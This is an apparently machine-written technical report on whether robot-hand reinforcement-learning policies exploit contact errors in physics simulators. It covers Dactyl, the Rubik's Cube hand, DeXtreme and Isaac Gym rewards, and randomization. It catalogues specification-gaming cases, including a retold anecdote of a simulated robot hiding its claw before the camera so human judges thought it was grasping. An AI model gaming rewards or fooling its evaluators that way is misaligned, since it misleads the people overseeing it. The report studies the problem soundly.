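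*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) describes a more specific precaution for a simulated hand that learned to turn a nut on a fixed joint with no thread. The researchers made the nut extra thick so that the policy would not learn to push hard on it from below. Pushing hard would have had little downside in this simulation, because the joint held the nut in place regardless of the force. The researchers called the strategy suboptimal and did not attribute it to a contact error.

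### Resting on jamming forces

A policy could benefit from jamming forces if they pressed on the surfaces, because this would raise the friction limit. In Le Lidec and colleagues' test, the jamming forces did not hold the cube any more firmly.

A policy could profit most from false contact in a gap between two parts of the same rigid body, such as two ridges on the palm. If the solver adds equal and opposite forces on the two sides of a cube in the gap, the palm bears both, so no motor has to support them. The cube then sticks as if squeezed. Under a drop penalty, the policy would benefit from leaving the cube there, whereas a real cube with a little clearance would slide out. This is an inference from how solvers work, not a documented case.

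Real cubes also get stuck, so a recording of a wedged cube in simulation may show realistic behavior. *ISyHand* (2025) describes a policy trained in Isaac Gym and run on a physical hand, where the cube's corners frequently caught between two fingers or two segments of a finger. To identify false jamming, a researcher would have to check the contact forces for a squeeze that neither the motors nor the object's weight can explain.

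### Riding the push of depenetration

Depenetration can remove an overlap in one step even if it built up over many steps. Suppose one finger presses a cube against a second finger and sinks 10 millimetres into the cube over a tenth of a second, a speed of 0.1 metres per second. The second finger then lifts. If the engine removes the whole overlap in one step of 1/120 second, the cube moves away at 1.2 metres per second, twelve times the speed at which the first finger sank in.

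A reward for turning the cube also rewards this jump if it turns the cube the right way. On a cube 5 centimetres wide, a 10-millimetre shift at the edge of a face corresponds to a turn of about 0.4 radians, which is Dactyl's whole tolerance. The drop penalty discourages large jumps, because the episode ends if the cube flies off the palm. Training would therefore favour small, repeatable jumps over the violent ejections that people notice.

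*Toward Sim-to-Real Directional Semantic Grasping* (Iqbal, Tremblay and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest first-hand report of an exploit. The researchers trained a robot with a two-jaw gripper to pick up cans, boxes and bottles from a chosen direction. The policy received a reward if the object was still in the gripper after the lift and a penalty for moving the object before the grasp. It learned to press the gripper down on top of the object until the jaws snapped into place around it, which real objects of this kind are too rigid to allow.

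Iqbal and colleagues blamed a deficiency in the physics engine without naming the mechanism, but depenetration would produce a sudden snap once the jaws had sunk in far enough. Pressing straight down may also have kept the object from moving sideways, avoiding the penalty. They stopped the behaviour by penalizing contact forces on the fingertips before the grasp. This changed the reward, not the physics, so it does not meet the test described earlier. Still, they saw a trained policy earn its reward with a motion that real jaws could not make.

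Ejections that no policy exploits, like those of Zhou and colleagues' cans, are more common. Overlap at the start of an episode can cause similar trouble when researchers copy human hand poses onto a robot hand. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) warns that starting training from copied poses with large overlaps can make the simulator unstable. *DexLink* (2026) searches for nearby finger positions without overlap before the simulation begins. Both papers treat the overlap as an obstacle to training, not as something a policy learned to exploit.

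A violent jump can have causes other than contact. In *Humanoid hand explodes on collision*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user described a humanoid robot that fell on its hands. Its fingers then shook until the robot shot into the air. A reply blamed unresolved contacts between the fingers, but the shaking continued after the user switched collisions off. A later reply blamed the finger joints instead.

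### A forum report on depenetration velocity

Another user of Nvidia's forum described a trade-off between violent ejection and lasting overlap. The user was training a policy in Isaac Gym to grasp a box with a simulated human hand, which had 45 degrees of freedom in the finger joints and six for the hand's position and orientation. The box stayed in place without the hand, but when the program placed the two together, the box popped away and spoiled the starting position.

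The user's maximum depenetration velocity was 1,000 metres per second, in effect no limit, with four position iterations and one velocity iteration. As a workaround, the user lowered the limit to 1 metre per second. The user noted that other tasks mostly used 100 or 1,000. The hand then penetrated the box, and the user reported that the grasp policy performed badly as a result.

The cause remains unclear. The user had displayed the collision shapes and seen no overlap at the start, so something other than initial overlap may have triggered the ejection. The new limit of 1 metre per second was also not especially low for a grasp, since it lets PhysX remove about 8 millimetres of overlap in a step of 1/120 second. If the user's step was similar, the overlap probably lasted because the fingers kept pushing in or because four iterations were too few.

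The hand model may have contributed. It came from *HandoverSim* (2022), a benchmark in which a simulated person hands objects to a robot. The benchmark moves the human hand and the object along recorded paths and disables collisions between them, because the simulation was otherwise unstable. The forum user needed contact between the hand and the object.

This is one user's account, and it includes no success rates or comparison between settings. It is also evidence against an exploit, since the user blamed the overlap for a worse policy.

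### Gripping shapes that the real object lacks

If a simulator uses a mug's convex hull as its collision shape, the hole in the handle becomes solid and a finger can push on it. A policy rewarded for turning the mug can earn reward this way. On hardware, the finger enters the hole and either misses or catches on the far side. No known report describes a trained hand doing this, so it remains an inference.

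*Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024) gives a first-hand report of a policy exploiting a different modelling error, a slightly misplaced joint in a simulated microwave. The policy, trained without human demonstrations, learned to open the microwave in an unnatural way that the researchers judged would not work on the real one. The error affected how the microwave moved rather than its contacts, but the case shows that training can find a small mistake in an object model.

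A policy could also exploit contact that the simulator fails to compute. In *Shadow Hand model self collisions*, another Nvidia forum thread, a user found that the fingers of a simulated Shadow Hand passed through each other. A reply explained that the model computes contact only for listed pairs of shapes. A policy could learn to move one finger through another to reach the cube, but real fingers would collide. The user did not report a policy that did this.

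An evaluation can also count collision failures as successes. Abuelsamen describes a simulated handover by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues in which one hand holds an object without moving and a trained second hand takes it. The highest success rate, 94% over 100 episodes with one object, includes cases where the object passed through the first hand because the simulator failed to resolve the collision. It is unknown whether the second hand had learned to cause these failures.

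### How strong is the record?

| Case | Hand or robot | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Jaws pressed down until they snap around the object (Iqbal and colleagues) | Two-jaw gripper | Demonstrated exploit, by observation only |
| Microwave opened by a misplaced joint (*Reconciling Reality through Simulation*) | Robot arm | Demonstrated exploit, but not of contact |
| Peg that ends up inside the container's wall (*Midas*) | Two-jaw gripper | Simulator fault in a trained policy, possibly an exploit |
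| Object that passes through the giver's hand (Abuelsamen) | Multi-fingered hands | Simulator fault in a trained policy |
| Ejected box, then lasting overlap (Nvidia forum) | Simulated human hand | Simulator fault seen during training |
| Objects entangled in the hand (*D-Grasp*) | Simulated human hand | Simulator fault in fixed poses |
| Pinches that depend on unrealistic friction (*Closing the Reality Gap*) | Multi-fingered hands | Inference |
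| Jamming forces, filled hollows, fingers that pass through each other | Multi-fingered hands | Inference |

The peg case comes close to an exploit. In *Midas*, 95% of the successful insertions after training in Bullet ended with the peg well off to one side, at positions where it must have overlapped the container. But the container had a funnel, and if its walls had been solid, they might have guided the same motion into the hole.

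A famous example of a faked grasp doesn't belong in the table because contact physics played no part in it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such anecdotes, retells a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to exploit their single viewpoint by placing its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

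Failures on real hands don't establish that a policy profited from false contact either. In *RoboPSer* (2026), policies trained in Isaac Lab to spin a pen failed all 50 real attempts on each of two tasks, but wrong friction or slow motors could also have caused this. *ReDex* (2026) attributes the failures of its simulation-trained policies to errors in contact timing and force. Success at flipping objects rose from 14% to 86% after people manually corrected individual fingers and the researchers trained a new policy with force sensing. The improvement shows that contact was going wrong on the robot, but not that the original policy had exploited false contact in simulation.

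Few cases may be documented because the exploit is uncommon in hands. Overlap often makes a task harder to learn. In *Midas*, the policy trained in Bullet reached about 75% success after 20 rounds of training, compared with over 90% in the simulator that prevents overlap. Tang and colleagues found something similar when they trained an arm to insert pegs. Policies trained without regard to overlap stayed below 40% success, even when successes with overlap were counted. They should have scored well on that measure if overlap were an easy shortcut. Discarding episodes with deep overlap and reducing the reward for shallower overlap raised success to between 84.9% and 87.6%. Turning a cube also requires the fingers to let go repeatedly, which a finger stuck inside the cube can't do.

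The other explanation is that researchers seldom look for these exploits. Iqbal and colleagues described theirs in a few sentences of a methods section, and the dataset builders discard suspicious grasps without studying them. A developer who sees a strange grip has good reason to change the reward and move on. Small kicks and slightly unphysical holds would be harder to notice than a gripper snapping around a can.

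The second explanation fits the record better, because the correction test needs only a trained policy and a second contact setting, yet none of these reports applies it to a dexterous hand. The results from pegs and grippers give some reason to doubt that gross clamping is common in cube turning, but they provide little evidence about subtler exploits.

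## How did OpenAI set rewards and randomization, and what did its robot tests show?

Dactyl's reward depended on how far the cube turned and whether it fell, not on how the fingers held it. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied friction, mass, motor strength and many other settings between simulations. They did not list contact softness among the settings they varied or those they calibrated against the real hand. Policies trained without the variation failed on the robot almost immediately. They had overfitted to their simulator, but the tests don't show how much of the overfitting was related to contact.

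### The reward

Write dₜ for the angle, in radians, between the cube's orientation and its target at step t. Each step earns

rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁,

plus 5 if the cube reaches the target and minus 20 if it falls. There are no other terms.

Over several steps towards the same target, the angles in between cancel. For three steps,

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + (d₂ − d₃) = d₀ − d₃.

A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum. If the hand rocks the cube half a radian towards the target and half a radian back, it gains 0.5 in reward and then loses it. If the reward had counted progress without subtracting for turning away, the policy could have collected reward forever by rocking the cube.

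Dactyl's discount factor is 0.998 per step, so a loss one step later counts for 0.2% less than the gain before it, and the rocking motion gives a net reward of only 0.001. Leaving the cube closer to the target always gives more reward than rocking it back.

No term in the reward depends on contact forces, overlap or effort, so if the simulator turns the cube 0.4 radians towards its target while pushing overlapping bodies apart, the policy receives a reward of 0.4, the same as for any other turn of that size.

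Neither of Dactyl's networks received contact forces as an input. The Shadow Hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, but Andrychowicz and colleagues left them out because they would have been hard to simulate. Each sensor measures the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon, which also changes with temperature, air pressure and the shape of the contact. Without this input, the policy couldn't learn to react to simulated forces that a real sensor would never measure. It could still benefit from false forces without sensing them, because training reinforces any behavior that earns reward.

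### How much risk of a drop is worth taking?

The drop penalty equals four target bonuses, which sounds severe, but how careful it makes the policy depends on what else is at stake. Take a target 2 radians away. The hand has to turn the cube by 1.6 radians to come within the tolerance of 0.4, so a success pays 1.6 + 5 = 6.6. Suppose the attempt ends in a drop with probability p, before the cube has made any progress. The expected reward is

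6.6(1 − p) − 20p,

which is zero at p = 6.6/26.6, or about 25%. If the episode ended after this one target and the only alternative were to do nothing, the policy should accept any move with a lower risk than that.

An episode can run to 50 targets, however, and a drop forfeits all that remain. Let V be the discounted reward expected from the later targets. If the hand could decline a risky attempt and still collect V, the break-even risk would fall to

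p = 6.6/(26.6 + V).

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that every later target is certain to be reached, earns a reward of 6.6 and takes four seconds. Because of that delay, each reward counts for about 90% as much as the one before.

| Later targets | V | Break-even drop risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 25 | 13% |
| 10 | 40 | 10% |
| 49 | 62 | 7% |

The last rows differ little because a reward 28 seconds away already counts for only half.

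Dactyl's policy couldn't decline a target in this way. The next target appeared only after a success, and in training the episode ended after eight simulated seconds without one. Running out of time carried no penalty, but the policy still lost V. If a policy has ten targets to come and its only way of reaching the current one is risky, it should therefore try even at a risk of 70%. If it also has a safe way that takes one second longer, it should avoid the quick one at any risk above about 2%.

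The reward therefore favours the grip least likely to drop the cube while still reaching the target in time, whether or not that grip is physically possible. With ten targets to come, reducing the risk of a drop by one percentage point adds about 0.66 to the expected reward, as much as turning the cube another 38 degrees. A finger that hooked under the cube by sinking into it could gain this advantage repeatedly.

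Andrychowicz and colleagues reported no such grip. Both in simulation and on the robot, they saw grasps that people also use, such as a pinch between two fingertips and a three-finger tripod. This is evidence that Dactyl did not hold the cube mainly by crude clamping, but they identified the grasps by eye, and a pinch with a few millimetres of overlap would look the same.

### What the calibration measured

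Before randomizing anything, Andrychowicz and colleagues fitted the simulated hand to the real one. They recorded each real finger as its joints curled inward and then extended, each time until they stopped, and again as the joints swung back and forth. Recording the whole hand took a few minutes.

A program then replayed the same commands in the simulator and compared the joint angles after one second. It changed one parameter at a time and kept a change only if it reduced the error by more than 0.1%. The fit covered 264 values in total. For each joint, these were damping, resting position, dry friction, stiffness, the limits of the range and a margin. For each motor, they were the gain, the force range and the backlash, which is the slack a motor takes up before the joint moves.

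None of them describes the contact between a fingertip and the cube. The word "margin" could mislead, because MuJoCo uses it for two settings. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* defines a joint's margin as the distance from its limit at which the limit begins to act. The margin that affects contact is set on a collision shape, and the calibration did not include it.

Contact softness would have been hard to fit from this data anyway, because the motion of a finger that isn't pressing on anything doesn't show how far its rubber tip yields under load. Measuring that would take a different experiment, such as pressing the fingertip against a force gauge and recording how far it flattens.

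### What varied between simulations

The calibrated values served as the centre of many of the random ranges. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new physical parameters and kept them until the end:

| Parameter | Random change |
|---|---|
| Size of the cube | × 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Mass of the cube and the parts of the hand | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | × 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Joint damping | × 0.3 to 3.0 |
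| Motor gain | × 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Joint limits | normal noise, 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, in each direction | normal noise, 0.4 m/s² |

According to the paper, the list of randomized parameters is complete, so MuJoCo's two settings for contact softness, solref and solimp, stayed the same in every simulation. Friction was the only contact property that varied directly.

Softness still varied indirectly, because in MuJoCo a finger sinks further into a lighter object. In the earlier two-finger pinch with 10 newtons, each finger would sink 4 millimetres into the lightest cube and 1.3 millimetres into the heaviest. A trick that needed one exact depth would therefore have failed in many of the simulations, but one that worked at any depth of a few millimetres would still have worked, because every simulation allowed some overlap.

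A second group of changes stood in for effects that the simulator left out:

- **Motors.** Each command received random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of its range, along with smaller errors, some of which lasted for the episode. Each motor had a 50% chance per episode of responding one policy step late, a delay of about 80 milliseconds. A simple model added backlash, with the amount drawn around the calibrated value.
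- **Pushes on the cube.** In some episodes a random push was likely to come about once in 80 seconds, and in others more than once a second. In each direction, its typical size was a tenth of the cube's weight. It faded slowly, losing half its strength in five or six seconds.
- **Lost markers.** A fingertip's tracked position sometimes froze for a second, or while another finger or the cube blocked the marker.

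The observations were also noisy. The cube's measured position had a constant error of typically 5 millimetres, plus a new error of about 1 millimetre at each step, and the measured fingertip positions were off by 1 to 2 millimetres. The policy therefore could not reliably detect overlaps of a few millimetres. It would have struggled to learn any exploit that required placing a finger to within a millimetre, especially with noisy and delayed motor commands. Exploits that tolerate such errors, such as pushing a finger in as far as it will go, would have been less affected.

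The pushes penalize a loose grip but would hardly disturb a false clamp, where two fingers have sunk into the cube and trapped it. A cube held this way can withstand far more than an extra tenth of its weight.

OpenAI also randomized the simulator's time step. Each 80-millisecond policy step contained ten physics steps of 8 milliseconds, each lengthened by a random amount that averaged between 0.1 and 0.8 milliseconds, depending on the episode. On average, this would increase the overlap that a moving fingertip can build up between two contact checks by at most about a tenth. These changes resemble the irregular timing of a real control loop more than they test the contact model.

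OpenAI randomized its simulations partly to prevent overfitting to a single simulated environment, but this does not prevent overfitting to a contact rule that they all share.

Dactyl's policy had a memory, so it could store information from earlier in an episode and adapt to the simulation it was in. After it had handled the cube for five seconds, researchers could tell from its memory in 80% of cases whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Such a policy doesn't need one behaviour that works in every simulation. In principle, if its fingers sank deeply into the cube in one episode, it could detect this and use a trick suited to it, then handle the cube differently in the next. Nobody has reported testing whether Dactyl's memory held information about contact.

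### What the robot tests showed

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran 100 trials in simulation and 10 on the robot for each policy, and counted how many targets it reached in a row. With motion tracking, the median was 50 in simulation and 13 on the robot. Those ten robot trials reached 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 targets.

Because each trial was limited to 50 successes, the failure rate per target is a more informative comparison than the median. The ten robot trials had 188 successes and 9 failures, since one trial reached the limit, for a failure rate of 4.6%. The simulated trials averaged 43.4 successes, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.6% if the risk was the same at every target. By this rough estimate, the policy failed about eight times as often on the real hand.

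To find out which randomizations mattered, the researchers trained four more policies, each with some or all of the randomizations removed. They alternated between all five policies on the same robot so that wear on the hand would affect them equally.

| Training | Median | Best of 10 trials | Failures per attempted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random changes | 13 | 50 | 4.6% |
| Without observation noise | 8.5 | 45 | 6.2% |
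| Without physics randomization | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Without unmodelled effects | 2 | 16 | 22% |
| Without any randomization | 0 | 6 | 48% |

The "unmodelled effects" are the motor delays and noise, the backlash, the lost markers and the pushes on the cube.

Ten trials per policy are few, but the largest differences are clear. Six of the ten trials with full randomization reached more than 7 targets, the most reached in any trial without physics randomization. The drop in the median from 13 to 8.5 when observation noise was removed is much less certain. The researchers suspected that this noise mattered little here because their motion tracking was so accurate. When cameras replaced the tracking system, removing the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Each row also covers only one trained policy, and another training run with the same settings might score differently.

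The bottom row is evidence that the policy overfitted to details of the simulator it trained in. It could turn the cube in that simulator, but six of its ten robot trials ended without a single success.

#### Why the tests don't isolate contact

Each comparison removed a group of changes at once. The physics group contained friction and cube size, which affect contact, but also joint damping, motor gain, joint limits and gravity. A policy trained with a single motor gain could drop a real cube because its fingers moved too far or too slowly, even if the simulated contact had been perfect. Removing the unmodelled effects lowered the median as much, and most of those effects concern motors and tracking.

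No policy trained with different contact softness, apart from the indirect effect of mass. All five policies, including the best one, could therefore have learned the same bad habits from a shared contact error, and the tests would then have shown the same pattern. The remaining difference between 0.6% and 4.6% could include the effect of a contact exploit, or it could come entirely from ordinary errors in the model of the hand.

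Several other results show how much the score could change for reasons unrelated to the simulated contact rule. In one, the researchers locked the wrist joint that tilts the palm and continued training the policy. Its median score on the robot rose from 13 to 28.5, while its average in simulation barely changed, from 43.4 to 44.2. The contact model had presumably stayed the same, so the moving wrist probably caused a good part of the earlier gap between simulation and robot. But the policy also handled the cube more deliberately with the wrist locked, and its new grips may have relied less on errors in the simulated contact. The two robot results also came from different times, and any repairs in between could have changed the hand.

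Software could matter as much as hardware. OpenAI recounted that one engineer kept getting much better results than colleagues with the same policy because the engineer's faster laptop hid a timing bug. A policy without memory reached a median of only 3.5 on the robot and often got stuck until time ran out.

The researchers also tried an octagonal prism, for which the median was 30 in simulation and 5 on the robot. With a ball, they managed only a few rotations in a row. This is the only result they thought a contact setting might explain, since they hadn't randomized any parameters for rolling. They also suggested that a ball is more sensitive to flaws in the hand, such as screw holes.

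The simulation may have modeled rolling poorly. By default, contacts in MuJoCo resist sliding but not rolling, and users must turn on rolling resistance separately. A real ball loses energy as it rolls on rubber. If the simulated ball rolled too freely, training would have been harder in at least one respect, because a ball that doesn't slow down is difficult to keep on a palm. The error would then be an ordinary mismatch, not an exploit. The researchers tried the ball only briefly and did not test either explanation.

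### Soft contact inside a Rubik's Cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same type of hand to manipulate an object with moving parts. They kept the three rewards, which were for progress towards the goal, 5 for reaching it and −20 for a drop. Each goal was now either to turn the whole cube so that another face pointed up or to rotate the top face by a quarter turn. The reward still had no term for contact or overlap.

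A Rubik's Cube also depends on contact between its own parts. When a finger pushes one of the small outer blocks, or cubelets, the force passes from block to block and turns the whole face. Real cubes are slightly elastic, which gives them what enthusiasts call forgiveness. If one face is a few degrees out of line, the pieces can give a little and snap into place, so a neighbouring face can turn.

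Akkaya and colleagues built their model from 26 rigid cubelets, each based on a cube 1.9 centimetres wide. The six at the centres of the faces could rotate about one axis and the other 20 about three, giving 66 degrees of freedom. The rest of the model's behaviour came from contact forces and friction between the cubelets. MuJoCo's soft contact let the cubelets overlap slightly under load.

When the model's pieces were perfect cubes, even a small misalignment of one face blocked the others. The researchers therefore bevelled every edge by 1.425 millimetres. For comparison, the middle of a face's outer edge moves about 1.5 millimetres when the face is 3 degrees out of line. Real cubelets have rounded corners for the same reason.

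The researchers also tried adding springs between the cube's pieces to represent its elasticity, but dropped the idea because MuJoCo's soft contacts already behaved in a similar way. Overlap was therefore useful in this model, because the simulated pieces sank into each other where real plastic pieces would bend or shift.

This makes it hard to separate a useful approximation from a contact error. A small overlap can reproduce the give of a real cube, but with enough force, the same softness might let a policy squeeze a face past pieces that would block it on a real cube. The calibration gave little protection against this. Akkaya and colleagues described it as very rudimentary, meant only to give randomization a plausible starting point.

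The robot's behaviour suggests that the policy did not rely on forcing misaligned faces to turn. After turning the whole cube, the hand usually lined up the faces before it tried to rotate one. The policy would probably not have learned this if misaligned faces had turned easily in simulation. The hand got stuck on some rotations, and the researchers saw it change its grip and try again. These observations come from videos and trials, with no count of how often each behaviour occurred and no comparison under stiffer contact.

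#### Random contact settings

Unlike the 2018 project, the Rubik's Cube project randomized contact softness. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) set the ranges, widening them as the policy improved. An appendix lists the settings separately for the Rubik's Cube and for the plain block used for comparison.

| Contact setting | 2018 cube | 2019 block | 2019 Rubik's Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Random | Random | Random |
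| solref and solimp (softness) | Fixed | Fixed | Random |
| Margin of collision shapes | Fixed | Fixed | Random |
| Gap | Fixed | Random | Random |

Changing the margin effectively makes the collision shapes thicker or thinner. The appendix's scale factor of 0.0005 suggests changes of around half a millimetre. In today's MuJoCo, the gap only widens the zone in which the engine lists a contact without applying a force. If the gap worked the same way in 2019, randomizing it would have barely affected how firmly the fingers could hold the block.

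Unlike the entries for margin and gap, those for solref and solimp do not distinguish between the cube and the hand, so they probably applied to both. They would then affect contact between finger and cube as well as between cubelets. Each setting was multiplied by a random factor. Small factors can change the penetration depth considerably. In the earlier 10-newton pinch, doubling the time constant in solref would increase the depth from 2 to 8 millimetres, and lowering the impedance in solimp from 0.95 to 0.90 would increase it from 2 to 4 millimetres.

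Hardening a contact is more difficult than softening it because MuJoCo's time constant must be at least two physics steps. Akkaya and colleagues report that ADR eventually varied the policy step for the Rubik's Cube between 50 and 130 milliseconds. OpenAI's *Robogym* (2020), the released code for these environments, defaults to ten physics steps per policy step. At that setting, the smallest permitted time constant would be between 10 and 26 milliseconds, depending on the policy step. MuJoCo's default is 20 milliseconds. If the same limit applied in 2019, many simulations could have had much softer contact than the default, but few could have had much harder contact.

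Randomizing softness should still discourage a policy from relying on one particular depth. It would not remove false holds that work over a wide range of depths, and the softest simulations might even make them easier. The policy also had a memory, which Akkaya and colleagues examined in more detail than the 2018 project had. They tried to read four parameters from the memory (cube size, cube mass, gravity and time step), none of which was a contact setting. They could read the cube's size with more than 80% accuracy, but its mass with only 50 to 60%, barely better than guessing.

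For the 2019 block, softness again varied only through the mass. By the end of training, ADR had widened the mass range to 23 to 179 grams. Across that range, the depth of the overlap in the two-finger example varies almost eightfold, compared with threefold in 2018.

#### Effects that nobody had modelled

Akkaya and colleagues recognized that ADR cannot randomize an effect that the simulator does not contain. To cover some of these effects, they added a second network that disturbed the hand's commands and pushed and twisted the cube. Its weights were random and changed with every episode. Because the network received the positions of the fingertips and the cube, its pushes depended on how the hand was holding the cube, unlike the random pushes used in 2018.

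They also tried training this network to make the policy fail, but the random version worked better when they moved policies between simulations, which they attributed to its greater variety. A trained network might have been more likely to target the weak points of a particular grip, including one that relied on false contact. But neither version could change how the fingers and the cube overlapped, because both only added disturbances on top of the existing contact rule.

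The researchers put a rubber glove on the robot hand, which changed its friction and shape. The policy could still rotate several faces and turn the cube over. They did not count successes, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the glove reduced performance, but it suggests that the policy didn't need one exact contact surface. A grip that only works when the simulated hand and cube overlap would already have failed on the bare hand.

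The best policy completed the hardest scramble in 2 of 10 robot trials. OpenAI wrote that friction and elasticity were extremely hard to measure and model for objects like these, and that ordinary domain randomization had not been enough. The comparison does not show what the random contact settings contributed, because they were only one part of a much larger set of changes. The hand had also changed, with rubber covering more of each fingertip to improve its grip. When the researchers ran the 2018 policy on the updated robot, its median with the block fell from 13 to 2, even though its training and its behavior in simulation had not changed.

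### Contact settings in later work

Hands, engines and training methods have changed since both projects, and OpenAI has archived Robogym and expects no further updates. Contact is still difficult to simulate. *Closing the Reality Gap* lists multiple contacts, soft materials and changing friction among the things that most engines simplify to save computation. *ConCent* (2026) states that reinforcement learning in simulation often exploits unrealistic contact, and that fitting and randomizing physical parameters often fail to prevent this. It offers this claim as motivation for a new method, not as a measured result from a hand like Dactyl.

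The more recent *RoboPSer* identified the motor settings and delays of its hand, then kept them constant while training its calibrated pen-spinning policies. It also identified contact parameters for each task and multiplied them by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. Dactyl's designers, by contrast, had calibrated and randomized the motors but never fitted the contact parameters. *RoboPSer*'s range is narrower than Dactyl's range for friction, which makes sense only if the identified values are close to the real ones.

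## How did Isaac Gym and DeXtreme change the rewards and randomization?

Isaac Gym's cube task rewards the hand at every step for how close the cube is to its target, with no penalty for dropping it. *DeXtreme* used a similar reward to train policies for a real hand and automatically widened many of the randomization ranges during training. On the robot, the resulting policy reached about twice as many targets in a row as one trained with hand-tuned ranges. Even with the wider ranges, every simulation used the same basic contact rule.

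### Thousands of hands on a graphics chip

In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues describe a simulator that runs the physics, rewards and learning on one GPU. OpenAI had split this work between CPUs and GPUs. After just under six hours of training on one GPU, the simulated Shadow Hand in *Isaac Gym* could reach 37 targets in a row. The Isaac Gym team say OpenAI took about 17 hours on a large cluster to get the same result. They did not test their Shadow Hand policies on a real robot.

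*DeXtreme* used a cheaper Allegro Hand, which has four fingers, 16 motor-driven joints and a fixed wrist. Its researchers simulated 16,384 hands on each of eight chips, or about 131,000 in total. With manually tuned randomization ranges, 32 hours of training produced roughly 42 years of experience. Each simulated hand moved at only about a tenth of real speed, so the speedup came entirely from the number of hands.

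The researchers estimated that renting similar computers would cost under $1,000 for their best kind of policy, compared with about $14,000 for Dactyl. At that price, a laboratory could afford to train a second policy with different contact settings and compare the two, but the paper reports no such run.

### What changes in the contact model

The move from MuJoCo to PhysX replaced soft contacts with rigid ones, and the overlap in a steady grip came to depend on how accurately the solver resolved the contacts. *DeXtreme* used a physics step of 1/60 second divided into two substeps, with eight position iterations and no velocity iterations. The policy acted every other physics step, or 30 times per second.

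A substep lasts 8.3 milliseconds, close to Dactyl's 8-millisecond physics step. If the engine checks for contact at every substep, a moving fingertip can travel about as far between checks as Dactyl's could. The solver runs eight iterations per substep, so it advances the bodies about one millisecond at a time. Makoviychuk and colleagues say this makes the forces converge much faster.

The missing velocity iterations could matter more, because without them the cube may keep some of the speed that the engine adds to separate it from a finger. *DeXtreme* doesn't report how often this happened. It also doesn't list the contact offset or the maximum depenetration velocity, so readers can't work out how deep the fingers could sink into the cube.

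*DeXtreme*'s policy, like Dactyl's, received no contact forces. Its 50 input numbers described the cube, the target, the joint angles and the previous command. The network that estimated future rewards during training did receive the forces and torques at the fingertips, so false forces could still influence which actions training reinforced.

Isaac Gym's standard Shadow Hand task gives the fingertip forces to the policy itself, without any randomization. A policy trained this way could learn to respond to a force that exists only in the simulator. Makoviychuk and colleagues say this version is unsuitable for a real hand because some of its inputs may not be available outside the simulator.

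### A reward for being close

Write d for the angle in radians between the cube and its target, and p for the cube's distance in metres from a fixed position in the hand. At each step, *DeXtreme*'s policy receives

r = 1/(d + 0.1) − 10p − 0.001‖a‖² − 0.25‖Δq‖² − 0.003‖v‖²,

plus 250 if d is below 0.1. Here a is the command to the 16 joints, Δq is the change in their target angles since the last step, and v is their velocity. Isaac Gym's original reward has the terms for angle, distance and command, and the same bonus. *DeXtreme* added the last two terms to slow the hand down. Its training tolerance of 0.1 radians is stricter than the 0.4 radians it used in tests.

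The following examples leave out the three small penalties on commands and motion:

| Situation | d | p | Angle term | Distance term | Total for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target reached | 0.09 | 1 cm | 5.3 | −0.1 | 255.2, with the bonus |
| Close to the target | 0.15 | 1 cm | 4.0 | −0.1 | 3.9 |
| Far from the target | 2 | 1 cm | 0.48 | −0.1 | 0.38 |
| Sliding off the palm | 2 | 10 cm | 0.48 | −1.0 | −0.52 |

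The motion penalties are small compared with these amounts. If all 16 joints turn at 1 radian per second, the velocity term subtracts about 0.05 per step. The penalty for squeezing is even smaller. A finger presses harder when its target angle is further beyond the point where the cube stops it, but during a steady squeeze neither the joint nor its target moves, so only the command term applies. That term subtracts at most 0.016 per step if each command is between −1 and 1. As with Dactyl, nothing in the reward discourages overlap or a grip stronger than the task needs.

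#### Holding the cube still

Dactyl's reward measured progress, so its policy received no reward while the cube stayed still, whereas *DeXtreme* gives a reward at every step, even if the cube never moves.

This can make it worthwhile to stop just short of a target. A cube held 0.15 radians away for three seconds, or 90 steps, earns 3.9 × 90 = 351. If the hand instead completes the target, it receives the bonus of 250 and a new target, say 2 radians away. Suppose it turns the cube at a steady pace and comes within 0.1 radians after three seconds. The average angle term along the way is

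ln(2.1/0.2)/1.9 ≈ 1.24,

so the turn earns about (1.24 − 0.1) × 90 = 102, and the total is 352. The two choices pay almost the same. A hand that needed much more than three seconds per target would earn more by stalling, unless a time limit stopped it.

The trained policies evidently didn't usually stall, because the policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 35 targets in a row in simulation. The calculation matters for contact exploits because the reward could favour a false clamp that only holds the cube. If the cube were trapped 0.3 radians from its target, the hand would earn 2.4 per step without turning it. To earn reward from a clamp, Dactyl's policy would have had to find one that also let it turn the cube.

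#### Where is the drop penalty?

*DeXtreme*'s published reward has no drop penalty. The code that Makoviychuk and colleagues printed for Isaac Gym adds a fall penalty when the cube is at least 0.24 metres from its target position, but they set that penalty to 0.0. They used the same reward for the Allegro Hand. MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose*, the documentation of a later version of the task, gives the same distance and penalty value and explains that a drop ends the episode without an additional penalty. *DeXtreme* does not state its fall distance, though it says that Isaac Gym's Shadow Hand task inspired its reward.

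Ending the episode can do the work of a penalty, because the policy loses all later rewards. With *DeXtreme*'s discount factor of 0.998, a steady reward of r per step has a total value of

r/(1 − 0.998) = 500r.

The loss then depends on how well the hand was doing:

| Situation | Average reward per step | Value lost in a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a target every three seconds | 3.9 | about 2,000 |
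| Holds the cube far from its target | 0.38 | about 190 |
| Leaves the cube hanging 10 cm away | −0.52 | about −260, a gain |

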